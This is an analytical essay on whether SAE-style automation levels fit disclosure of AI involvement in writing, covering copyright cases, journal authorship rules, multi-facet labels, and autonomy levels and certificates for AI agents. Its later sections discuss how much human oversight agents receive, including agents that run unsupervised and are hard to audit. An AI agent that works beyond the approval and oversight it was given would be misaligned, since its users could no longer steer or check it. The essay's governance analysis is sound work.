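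Fallback is the part of J3016 that fits AI writing worst. A Level 3 feature alerts the user to take over, but a chatbot usually gives no warning when it invents a reference. Xexéo observes that false output often reads coherently, so errors pass from drafts into publications and then into later literature reviews. A person who has to discover the failure unaided is supervising, which belongs to Level 2. Little, if anything, would therefore qualify as Level 3 on a writing scale modeled on J3016.

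The operational design domain carries over well to tools. A company can state that its program is meant for product descriptions, not contracts, although the makers of general chatbots set few such limits. But a finished text doesn't need a domain, because the reader can see what kind of text it is.

### Purpose, time and revision

J3016 can leave out strategic functions because the choice of destination hardly depends on the driving. A passenger who wants to go to the airport still wants to go there after the car changes lanes. Writers, however, often work out what they think by writing, and may change their thesis between the first draft and the second. When an AI produces the draft, it may settle the thesis without anyone having chosen it. Somebody who asks for "an essay on rent control" has named only a subject, so the system determines which side the essay takes.

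For delivery fleets, SAE International says that the software serves purposes a user has defined. This works for vans because the instruction "deliver these parcels" nearly determines where they must go, whereas "write an essay" leaves almost everything about the essay undecided.

Labels and driving levels also inform different people at different times. A driver who learns that a feature is Level 2 knows to keep watching the road, but a reader who learns that an article is Level 2 can't change how it was written. She can decide how far to trust it, which claims to check and whom to hold responsible. Those decisions depend on whether anyone checked the figures and who takes responsibility for them, and the division of labor is only weak evidence of either.

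Copyright registration is a better model for a statement about the past. The U.S. Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and to describe briefly what the human author contributed. In 2023 it registered *Rose Enigma*, an image that an AI system generated from a prompt and a hand-drawn illustration by the artist Kris Kashtanova. A note on the registration limits it to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that is clearly visible in the image. Readers can learn from the note which part came from the artist, even though it contains no number.

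Another difficulty is that writing has no single moment of handover. Fang and colleagues note that writing theorists commonly describe writing as recursive, meaning that writers keep returning to earlier stages. Suppose a person drafts a paragraph and a chatbot rewrites it. She restores half of her own sentences, asks the chatbot to smooth the transitions, then changes her mind about the conclusion and has it redo the opening. Each step could have its own level, but the finished paragraph is harder to classify. A driver who takes back the wheel doesn't change the miles the system drove, whereas each pass over the paragraph overwrites part of the one before, and some sentences end up mixing her words with the chatbot's.

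### Copyright and the prompt

The main copyright dispute is over people who write prompts and leave the rest to the system. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make them authors, "given current generally available technology". A prompt conveys ideas, and the system determines their expression.

To demonstrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also listed details of weather, lighting and lens. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The system also filled in what the prompt left open, such as the cat's breed and pose, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

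Revising the prompt many times doesn't change the Office's view. The Office compares this to rolling the dice again, and says the effort is irrelevant because copyright protects original expression, not hard work. A person can still claim copyright in any human expression that remains visible in the output, in creative changes to the output, or in a creative arrangement of several outputs. The registration for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, for example, covers the human-written text and the author's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images Midjourney generated.

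The Office also holds that the line between assistance and replacement depends on how someone uses a system, not on the system's inherent characteristics. Under J3016, by contrast, the manufacturer's design fixes the level, whatever the user does. The Office's approach suits texts better on this point, because the same chatbot can correct a comma or write a whole book.

Some lawyers think the Office is wrong about when a user counts as an author. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. The law firm Perkins Coie complains that the Office doesn't clearly explain why a user with enough influence over the result can't count as directing the work. That complaint has some force when a user can tell a model to change one clause and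 leave the rest of the page alone. The Office acknowledges that better control could change its conclusion. Still, a prompt much shorter than the text it produces will leave a good deal up to the system, even if the system follows the prompt exactly.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the applicant said that a computer had created an image autonomously, and a federal court ruled in 2023 that copyright protects only human creations. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it now appears settled that an AI cannot be the recognized author of a copyrighted work. The harder question of how far a person can be the author of what an AI generates remains open.

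*Allen v. Perlmutter* may help answer that. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Mondaq reports that he refined it through more than 600 prompts and that he compares the software to a camera, citing the 1884 photography case. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the generated elements from his claim and denied registration when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The Office defended that decision in January 2026, and Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that Allen was still asking the court to overturn it in July.

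### Journals and responsibility

Publishers reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Xexéo, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. Many publishers and scholarly societies have adopted or echoed this rule.

Under COPE's rule, an AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. This applies equally to an AI that wrote every sentence and one that only fixed the commas. Journals do publish papers by researchers who have died and can't answer for their work, but this exception is limited, because those researchers could have accepted responsibility while alive and their co-authors can vouch for the work.

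Some rules use "author" to mean both the person who worded a text and the person who answers for it. The Association for Computing Machinery requires authors to be identifiable people who contributed substantially and are accountable for the work, but it also lets them use AI to create content if they fully disclose doing so. The Brazilian research funder CNPq issued a policy in March 2026 that forbids researchers from submitting AI-generated content as if a human had authored it, yet makes authors fully responsible for that content, including any plagiarism or inaccuracies the tool introduced. These requirements are compatible as long as the person who answers for a paragraph need not have worded it. A researcher can therefore be the responsible author of a paragraph that she may not present as her own writing.

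### Six hard cases

The table shows who does each of the four jobs in six cases where the answers diverge.

| Case | Produces the words | Supplies the ideas | Decides what it says | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes an essay from an AI outline | Person | Largely the AI | Person | Person |
| An AI writes up a person's detailed argument | AI | Person | Person, if she checks the draft | Person |
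| A person publishes one AI draft out of fifty | AI | AI, within the person's request | Person, by choosing | Person |
| An AI polishes a non-native speaker's English | Person and AI | Person | Person, if he catches any changes of meaning | Person |
| A politician delivers a speechwriter's speech | Speechwriter | Both | Politician | Politician |
| An AI model proves a theorem and researchers confirm it | AI, with researchers' help | AI, building on earlier work | AI, with researchers confirming | The company, with no person named |

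The last column never names an AI, however much of the work the AI did. A number for the AI's share therefore can't show who is responsible, so a label would have to state that separately.

The Copyright Office sees no problem with the **AI outline**. The user consults the outline without incorporating it, so the essay remains a human work. A professor might disagree if the outline contained the essay's only original thought. Because the student wrote every word, a label based on wording would rank the essay near the bottom of the scale and omit the contribution the professor cares about most.

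A researcher might give a chatbot four pages of notes, with every step of the argument and the evidence for it, and have the chatbot write the article. If she revises and approves it, she can meet the medical editors' conditions for authorship. But in the Copyright Office's view, the generated sentences have no author, except where her own phrasing survives from the notes. Under the REAL Rating, the article would be Level 5, as would an article generated from a one-line prompt.

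Picking one draft from fifty raises the question of what lawyers call authorship by adoption. The idea goes back to a 1951 decision about engravings copied from old paintings. The court said that if a clap of thunder jolted a copyist's hand, he could adopt the accidental variation as his own. Some commenters to the Copyright Office argued that accepting an AI's output is similar. An association of Christian publishers compared a user who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps dabbing until the canvas looks right.

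Daniel Gervais, a law professor, replied that if he goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one, he has not become its author. The Office agreed with him, and that seems right for wording. Six yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one draft from fifty, while a page of prose takes hundreds of choices. But the person who picks the draft still decides to publish it, so readers can reasonably hold her responsible for what it says. Driving involves no similar selection, because drivers don't drive fifty routes and then choose which one to keep.

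**Language polishing** is less obviously risky, but the model may change a claim while improving the grammar, and a writer with limited English may not notice. Journals would still consider him the author, and he would be responsible for catching the error. The Office counts copy editing among the uses that assist human creativity, and Xexéo reports that the publisher Springer Nature distinguishes AI-assisted copy editing from generative editorial work. A label that treats polishing as substantial AI writing would hurt writers with limited English most, even though all the ideas are theirs.

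Writing and responsibility can be separated without AI. In a **ghostwritten speech**, the speechwriter writes the words, while the politician approves them, delivers them and takes the blame. Audiences know this and mostly don't mind. If a chatbot replaced the speechwriter, the politician would be just as responsible, but nobody would hold copyright in the generated passages. The help would probably also be less visible. Fang and colleagues cite research on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers are less likely to acknowledge help from an AI than the same help from a person.

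The hardest case is the proof about invariant subspaces that Anthropic posted on December 2, 2026. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The five-page paper settles the problem by constructing an operator that doesn't. It is signed "Claude, Anthropic". *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the paper's closing note, according to which an internal research model found the proof on November 14, and researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

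Perhaps nobody qualifies as the paper's author under a strict reading of the medical editors' conditions. Claude supplied the argument but can't be accountable for it, and it is doubtful whether the researchers, who can be accountable, made a substantial contribution by reading and confirming the argument and improving its presentation. A journal that follows COPE could not print the paper with Claude as an author.

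Some of the ideas also came from OpenAI's work. On November 5, Claude read a construction from an October OpenAI result on a more modest question, and the paper acknowledges the influence. Claude's construction joins copies of the same block through small disturbances, whereas OpenAI's keeps its blocks separate. A scale that runs from human to AI can't record this kind of influence.

In mathematics, readers can partly rely on checking where elsewhere they would rely on someone taking responsibility. The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) independently rebuilt that version and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the paper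 says, because no machine can confirm this. The two differ in small ways, including a factor of two in one estimate, but the auditors found that the formal statement matches the original problem. A reader can therefore trust the theorem without trusting Claude or Anthropic, but no comparable check exists for a newspaper column.

The byline is a poor guide to who did what. Twelve days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note on his own website. He says in the note that he found it while working with Claude, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Se ha demostrado la hipótesis de Riemann?* (2026). One paper carries the model's name and the other a person's, but readers can't tell from either byline how the person and the model divided the work.

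### Reporting contribution and nothing more

Supporters of graded labels can accept nearly all of this and reply that a level need only show what the AI contributed. Courts can decide who holds the copyright, journals who is listed as an author, and readers whom to blame.

It's a good reply, and current publishing rules make it stronger. If an AI can never be an author, its part in the work has to appear somewhere other than the byline. Xexéo describes that part as neither authorship nor irrelevant tool use. Scientific publishing already has a system called CRediT for listing what each human contributor did, such as designing the method or writing the first draft, without settling who counts as an author. Guidance from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society does something similar for AI by requiring authors to name the system, identify the sections that contain its output and briefly explain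 the level of use.

But the wording of several existing scales implies more than contribution. Poynton and Rahnama call theirs a Transparent Authorship Standard, and Rhode Island's lowest mark is "Human Authored". An essay written by hand from an AI outline is human-authored in one sense but arguably not in another, so a scale meant to report only contribution should avoid words like "authored" and "authorship".

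The label would also have to cover the contributions that people think should be disclosed. Fang and colleagues gave 727 people hypothetical cases in which a writer had used AI and asked whether the writer should disclose it. People were more likely to say yes when the writer could not have produced the AI's part alone, and when much of the AI's text went directly into the final version. How much effort the writer put in made no significant difference. A label based on how much work the AI saved would therefore miss what these people thought worth disclosing.

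When a writer had let the AI take the lead instead of deliberately steering it, readers saw more need for disclosure, but writers saw less. If writers decide for themselves what counts as a contribution, they may therefore leave out the cases in which an AI decided what the text would say.

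## One scale or several descriptions

On the REAL scale, a paragraph that a language model has lightly edited ranks above an essay that a person wrote by hand from an AI outline, while the Rhode Island scale reverses that order. The conflict could come from careless drafting, but it could also mean that the third premise of the case for graded labels is false, and that the ways of sharing work with AI don't fit into a single order from less AI to more.

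### Works that nobody can rank

Suppose a label scores AI's involvement in a text's ideas, wording and checking. Each scores 0 if AI had no part in it, 1 if a person and AI shared it, and 2 if AI did nearly all of it. One writer takes her ideas from a chatbot but writes and checks every sentence herself, so her essay scores (2,0,0). Another works out a detailed argument, has a chatbot write it up and checks the result himself, so his essay scores (0,2,0).

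Her essay involved more AI in the ideas and his involved more in the wording, so the scores alone don't determine which involved more AI overall. Mathematicians call this a partial order. One profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every facet and higher on at least one. So (2,1,0) ranks above (1,1,0), but (2,0,0) and (0,2,0) have no ranking until someone decides whether ideas or wording matter more.

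Such pairs are common. Three possible scores on each of three facets give 27 profiles, which form 351 pairs. In 162 of those pairs, or 46%, neither profile ranks above the other.

A six-level scale also has to put unlike profiles together. There are 27 possible profiles, so at least one level must hold five or more. Adding up the three scores doesn't help much, because the totals run only from 0 to 6 and seven profiles share the total of 3, including (2,1,0), (0,1,2) and (1,1,1). Adding also treats a point for wording as equal to a point for ideas, a judgment about importance that most readers wouldn't notice.

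J3016 avoids all this because its five questions are nested. Five yes-or-no answers could form 32 combinations, but a feature reaches each question only if it passes the one before, which leaves six outcomes. The scale is this neat partly because it leaves out some features that would break the sequence. A blind-spot warning, for example, watches the road while a person does all the steering. SAE International excludes such warnings from the taxonomy because they don't directly affect the vehicle's motion. The equivalent in writing is a chatbot that checks the references in a chapter it didn't help draft. That is an ordinary use of AI, so a disclosure scale can hardly leave it out.

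AI's involvement in checking is 0 whether an expert checked every figure or nobody checked anything. Readers care about the difference, so a useful description has to report who, if anyone, checked the work as well as what AI did.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades automated science from L0 to L4 by who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks and who validates the results. At L2, AI carries out substantial parts of the research and people verify them. Some L2 systems run a whole pipeline and others do much less, but all stay at L2 as long as human researchers must judge whether the results are valid and new. Readers can therefore use the grade to find out who signed off on the results, but it is a poor guide to how much of the work the AI did.

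### Documents with unlike parts

A single order would still leave the problem of mixed documents. Suppose a person writes nine paragraphs of a ten-paragraph report without AI (Level 0) and copies the other from a chatbot (Level 5). Under REAL's highest-part rule, the report is Level 5, the same as one written entirely by a chatbot. The average is 0.5, the same as for a report with five spell-checked paragraphs (Level 1) and five written without AI. Averaging also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and nobody has shown that they are.

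Labeling the whole document with the most common level among its paragraphs gives 0, which hides the one AI-generated paragraph. That paragraph could contain the drug doses. "AI wrote paragraph six, and a person wrote the rest" is a short and accurate description, but it can't be expressed as a single level.

Adding facets doesn't solve this by itself. With Xexéo's six-facet model, authors can label a paragraph, section, chapter or whole document. A whole-document label summarizes only the "dominant production process", so the ten-paragraph report would probably count as human-written. Xexéo warns that such a label isn't a sentence-by-sentence record. To find the generated paragraph, a reader needs labels on smaller parts of the document.

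### An older argument about levels

Engineers who study how people work with machines had much the same dispute decades ago. It goes back to a list of ten levels by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on operating undersea vehicles by remote control. The list, as reprinted by Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, runs roughly as follows:

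1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and decides for itself whether to inform the person.
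10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The levels describe different things, although the list arranges them as one scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, Levels 5 and 6 in what permission it needs, and Levels 7 to 9 in what it reports afterwards. A computer at Level 7 and another at Level 8 could take exactly the same actions. A program that offers three options, then carries out the top one unless somebody objects within a minute, fits both Level 3 and Level 6. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000, with some concern, that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

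*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic. A hospital monitor, for example, might collect a patient's readings and flag a dangerous pattern automatically, while a doctor chooses the treatment and a nurse gives it. The model would also describe the work of a researcher who has AI search and summarize the literature, then decides what to argue and writes the paper without AI.

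Some researchers still wanted a single number, so they combined the four functions into an overall "degree of automation", which rises as automation gets stronger or extends to choosing and carrying out actions. They predicted that a higher degree would make routine work easier but leave people worse at coping when the automation failed. Pooled results from experiments, mostly with novices in laboratories, fit the prediction. If the prediction holds generally, a single ranking is useful even though it discards detail. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it does, because in their twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, such models were of little use for predicting how people performed.

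The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is harsher. A task force of the board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many military studies of levels of autonomy and called them "not particularly helpful" for design and even "counter-productive", because they drew attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. The task force also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, since a person may have to take part in some functions while the computer performs others alone.

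The task force told the Department of Defense to abandon levels. It wanted designers to state which functions the person and the computer each perform, for every role from vehicle operator to mission commander. Designers would also state how that division changes during a mission and what trade-offs each choice creates elsewhere in the system. The complaint that levels neglect teamwork matters mainly to designers, who can still change the system. But the point that several levels can apply at once also holds for any text that a person wrote from research done by AI.

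Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes. A pacemaker has high automation and low human control, playing the piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise cuts. He criticizes J3016 for adopting an "unnecessary trade-off".

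That objection is only partly fair to J3016, which divides up subtasks and avoids the word "control". When the system takes over steering, the driver does less of it. The objection is much stronger for writing. A lawyer who specifies every clause of a contract and rejects twelve AI drafts has a great deal of control over it, while someone who accepts a chatbot's first draft has very little. If AI wrote every word of both contracts, a scale that measures only its share of the wording gives them the same grade.

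### Facets and task lists

Xexéo argues that no single scale can capture distinctions like these. His April 2026 model describes a text on six facets, each with its own levels.

| Facet | What it describes | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Changes to an existing draft | F0, none | F4, restructuring of the whole text |
| Generation | How the text came into being | G0, fully human-authored | G5, a designed multi-step process |
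| Evaluation | How anyone checked it | E0, no review | E4, multi-stage or independent validation |
| Intent | Why the author used AI | I0, no use or unspecified | I4, help with concepts and argument |
| Control | Who directed the process | C0, fully human-controlled | C4, a largely autonomous pipeline |
| Traceability | Whether others can reconstruct the process | T0, no record | T4, independently verifiable records |

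Generation has the most steps. G1 is autocomplete or small suggestions, G2 is text from a simple prompt, G3 is text from a detailed prompt, and G4 is text from a back-and-forth conversation. For everyday use, Xexéo recommends a core of Form, Generation and Evaluation. An author can write these as a short code, which software can expand into a sentence.

The two texts that REAL and Rhode Island rank differently don't have to be ranked if all six facets are reported. The lightly edited paragraph is roughly F3 (local changes of style) and I1 (help with language), while the essay from an AI outline is F0 and I4. But the core code leaves out Intent. An author who gives only that code for the essay would report F0, G0 and full human review, the same as if she had used no AI, so somebody still has to decide which facets matter enough to report.

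The individual facets have the same ordering problem. A one-line prompt (G2) leaves more to the system than a long conversation in which the author keeps redirecting it (G4), so a higher Generation number doesn't always mean more AI involvement. On Evaluation, a higher number means more thorough checking, so adding the six numbers would be meaningless.

Detail also has drawbacks. The core facets allow 150 combinations, and all six allow 18,750. Xexéo acknowledges that more decisions can bring inconsistency, fatigue and false precision, and his own paper is an example. He rates its traceability T2 in one place, which means that prompts or excerpts are available, and T3 in another, which requires full logs and intermediate versions. He also rates it E3, which requires a person to review the entire text, but the reason he gives is that he reviewed its structure and main claims. Authors in a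 hurry will probably make more of these mistakes.

Task-by-task statements don't use numbers. In the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which Kari Weaver introduced in 2024, authors name the tool and describe its use under headings such as methodology, data analysis and translation. GAIDeT, a 2025 scheme for research publications, has a similar aim. Xexéo says it is meant to replace vague declarations such as "ChatGPT was used to improve clarity" with a more precise account of what AI contributed. Readers don't need a key to understand that AI translated the abstract and drew one chart. An editor can't use such statements to rank papers, but she can use them to find every paper in which AI analyzed the data, which is probably more useful.

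Each task can also have its own levels. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open AI model for mathematics and search, includes a five-level scale just for running and monitoring experiments. At L2, AI launches experiments from fixed templates. At L3, it designs routine experiments and refers major failures to people, and at L4 it runs a series of experiments toward assigned objectives. At L5, it also chooses the research questions, which is arguably a different task from running experiments.

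### Two axes for AI mathematics

Google DeepMind has proposed using two ratings, rather than one or six. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) start from the driving levels and argue that a scale for AI mathematics needs at least two axes. The first is autonomy, graded H (primarily human), C (collaboration) or A (essentially autonomous). The second is mathematical significance, graded from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough). The team graded its own results on both axes. Those results came mainly from Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs.

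| Significance | H, primarily human | C, collaboration | A, essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | | | Several Erdős problems |
| 1, minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2, publishable | Arithmetic volumes; complexity bounds | Independence polynomials; a generalization of problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3, major advance | | | |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | | | |

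The Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and hundreds remain open. Most of those that Aletheia solved turned out to be elementary, though anyone who heard only that an AI had solved one by itself, after decades, would probably expect a breakthrough. One, from 1980, was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 test for choosing China's high school Olympiad team, and Feng and colleagues left it out of the table. These solutions rank above the arithmetic volumes paper on autonomy but below it on significance. Rating significance doesn't show who did the work, but it stops readers from mistaking autonomy for importance.

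The eigenweights paper gets an A because AI produced all its mathematics in response to three human requests. People wrote the final text because the human authors believe that only people can take responsibility for a paper. Its REAL rating could be Level 2, because people wrote the text, or Level 4, because the AI contributed as much as a co-author. The A rating doesn't have this ambiguity because Feng and colleagues base it only on the core mathematical content.

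Their definition also leaves out conversations in which AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but makes no mathematical contribution of its own. The grade is then H, even if the research might never have happened without the conversation. Selection by people doesn't count either. In the Erdős project, people graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 13 that correctly answered the question as intended, yet the successful ones still get an A. On the 2020 scale for language, by contrast, Standage's choice among GPT-2's answers kept his interview at Level 3.

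Feng and colleagues also suggest a more detailed "Human-AI Interaction Card" that lists each request and response in order. The card for the independence polynomials paper shows that AI fully solved the first question. For a harder extension, it produced an outline with the crucial ideas, and people then worked out the details and found simpler proofs. Readers cannot learn this from the letter C alone. However, the cards work best for short, orderly exchanges, and Feng and colleagues accept that other collaborations may not fit the template.

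The rows for Levels 3 and 4 were empty in early 2026, but some later results may belong there. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists results by OpenAI's Astra model on ten open problems, released in August with computer-checked proofs for all ten. Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem followed in December. Level 3 requires publication in one of the top five general mathematics journals, and peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, so the invariant subspace paper can't qualify yet.

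The significance axis doesn't transfer easily to other fields either. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) announced the mathematics grades in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, which also presented results in computer science. They didn't grade the computer science results because that field publishes mostly through conferences. Instead, they described where the papers were headed.

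### When one number is enough

A defender of the single scale can fairly reply that one number is quick to read and easy to compare, and that any summary leaves something out. J3016 merges two axes for simplicity. One of the people behind it told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), that the levels are only a convention, but that critics couldn't have their arguments without them.

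The reply is right about the ends of the scale. However the facets are weighted, a text that scores (0,0,0) ranks lowest and one that scores (2,2,2) ranks highest. Of all pairs of profiles, 54% have the same order under any weighting. The share may well be higher among real texts, because people who take their ideas from a chatbot often take its wording too. But J3016 is weaker support than it seems, because a full description of a driving automation system needs its operational design domain as well as its level.

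A single ranking also works when one institution chooses it for one purpose. The Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale, which Xexéo calls the most influential educational example, sets out how much AI students may use in an assignment, from none to full integration. A teacher knows whether the assignment is meant to test ideas or prose, so she can decide which kind of help counts as more AI use. The publisher of an article can't choose one ranking for all its readers, because an editor judging the style and a patient checking a dose need to know different things.

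Separate grades can fit in a short label. The eigenweights paper's grade, A2, is two characters long. A label for texts could use three digits, one each for ideas, wording and checking, and readers could look at whichever one they needed.

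## Levels of autonomy for AI agents

An AI agent resembles a car more closely than a text does, because it changes things while it works and its user may be watching. It sends a message, deletes a file or pays a bill, whereas a text stays as it is until somebody corrects it. If the driving levels apply to anything besides driving, they should apply to agents.

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. Proposals for grading agents also differ. Some grade what the agent may do, and others the software that runs it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade the user's role.

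### Five roles for the user

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. For example, if a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialized agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The user can have one of five roles, numbered L1 to L5.

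| Role | What the user does | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions | Helps when called on, or suggests something | Directly, since the agent acts only on the user's call or approval |
| L2, collaborator | Shares the planning and does some of the tasks | Shares the planning and does other tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any point |
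| L3, consultant | Gives preferences, expertise and feedback | Plans and carries out most of the work | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
| L4, approver | Approves consequential actions and clears blockages | Plans and does everything else | Answers when asked, and can choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| L5, observer | Reads the activity log, if anything | Plans, acts and makes every decision | Only by switching the agent off |

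Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the roles with an agent that always has the same model and tools and always gets the same request, to explain generative AI's economic impact in the United States. An operator opens a search engine herself, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, gives it the reports to read and keeps the data analysis for herself. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article.

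A consultant can't edit the plan directly, but the agent will redo it if she asks for a change. An approver sees the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for her comments. It asks her for a password or a signature, and otherwise skips articles it can't open. An observer makes the request and later receives a finished report with charts.

The consultant and approver roles are the hardest to tell apart because the agent does most of the work in both. They differ in what the agent asks the user. It might ask a consultant what she wants from the final report, but it would ask an approver to confirm a format it had already chosen.

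A higher level isn't necessarily better. The operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the collaborator role suits someone learning a skill. The approver role suits tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions, though a bored user may start to approve everything. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed environments such as simulations, and for work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

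Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the roles to 30 products and found that most cover a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent runs from L2 to L4 and requires approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's browser, Comet, is at L4 to L5 and works by itself once started. HubSpot's agents for businesses are at L1 to L3 during setup, but at L5 when they run on automatic triggers. An agent's level therefore depends on the task it is doing, much as a driving level applies to the feature engaged rather than to the car.

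### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a simple agent can have high autonomy on a narrow task.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with a browser, a code editor and a payment card has more agency, but it has less autonomy if it stops to ask for feedback.

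Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support for separating autonomy from capability, since it concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. A developer can make a capable agent ask more often just by changing its settings, but can't make a weak model suitable for L4 the same way. An agent at L4 has to recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and choosing a level for a model doesn't give it that judgment.

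J3016 also bases a feature's level on its design, so both schemes describe what the developer intends the person to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the word "autonomy", which SAE International avoids for driving, but they tie it only to the absence of the user. That removes much of the ambiguity SAE was worried about.

### Autonomy certificates

If developers choose the level, other people need some way to learn what they chose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a digital certificate that states the highest level at which an agent can operate. It would work as follows:

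1. The developer prepares an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The model for this is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting.
2. The developer submits the case to an outside body, along with a working copy of the agent for private testing.
3. The outside body runs its own tests to see whether the agent's behavior matches the case.
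4. If it does, the body issues the certificate, and the developer stores it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case and tries again.

A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, for example, the agent may meet new situations in which it should ask for approval, so the developer has to renew the certificate. Minor updates could go through a quicker review, but renewal could still burden companies that change their models and tools every few weeks.

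The certificate would help testers decide what to examine. For an agent at L4 or L5, they might concentrate on its long-term planning, and for one at L2 or L3, on when and how it asks for feedback. The certificate could also correct misleading safety tests that count an agent as dangerous only if it can complete some task alone, such as earning its own revenue. An L4 agent that can't complete the task alone might do so with one click of approval from a user, which would make it about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no approval.

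Developers who combine several agents could also use the certificates. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

The certificate is like a driving level stated with its operational design domain, except that it sets a maximum. An agent certified for L4 could still do a particular job at L2, so someone who receives an email from the agent would learn from the certificate how much it was allowed to do alone, but not whether a person had approved that email.

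### What other schemes grade

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, follow the driving levels more closely. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They separately grade how much effect the agent can have on its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. An agent that recommends trades and one that executes them could need equally little direction, but the second can do far more damage.

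At A.4, the system performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight when those circumstances don't hold. In a car, relying on a person in that way would be closer to SAE Level 3 than Level 4.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) grades software systems by which of their own decisions an AI may change. For example, in a program that decides what to delete from a computer's fast memory, a self-tuning system may adjust the program's settings, a self-rewriting system may replace its code, and a self-architecting system may redesign the larger system around it. People still decide the system's purpose at every level. Because the scale doesn't measure how much work an AI does, an AI that makes a billion deletion decisions a day receives no grade unless it can also change how those decisions are made.

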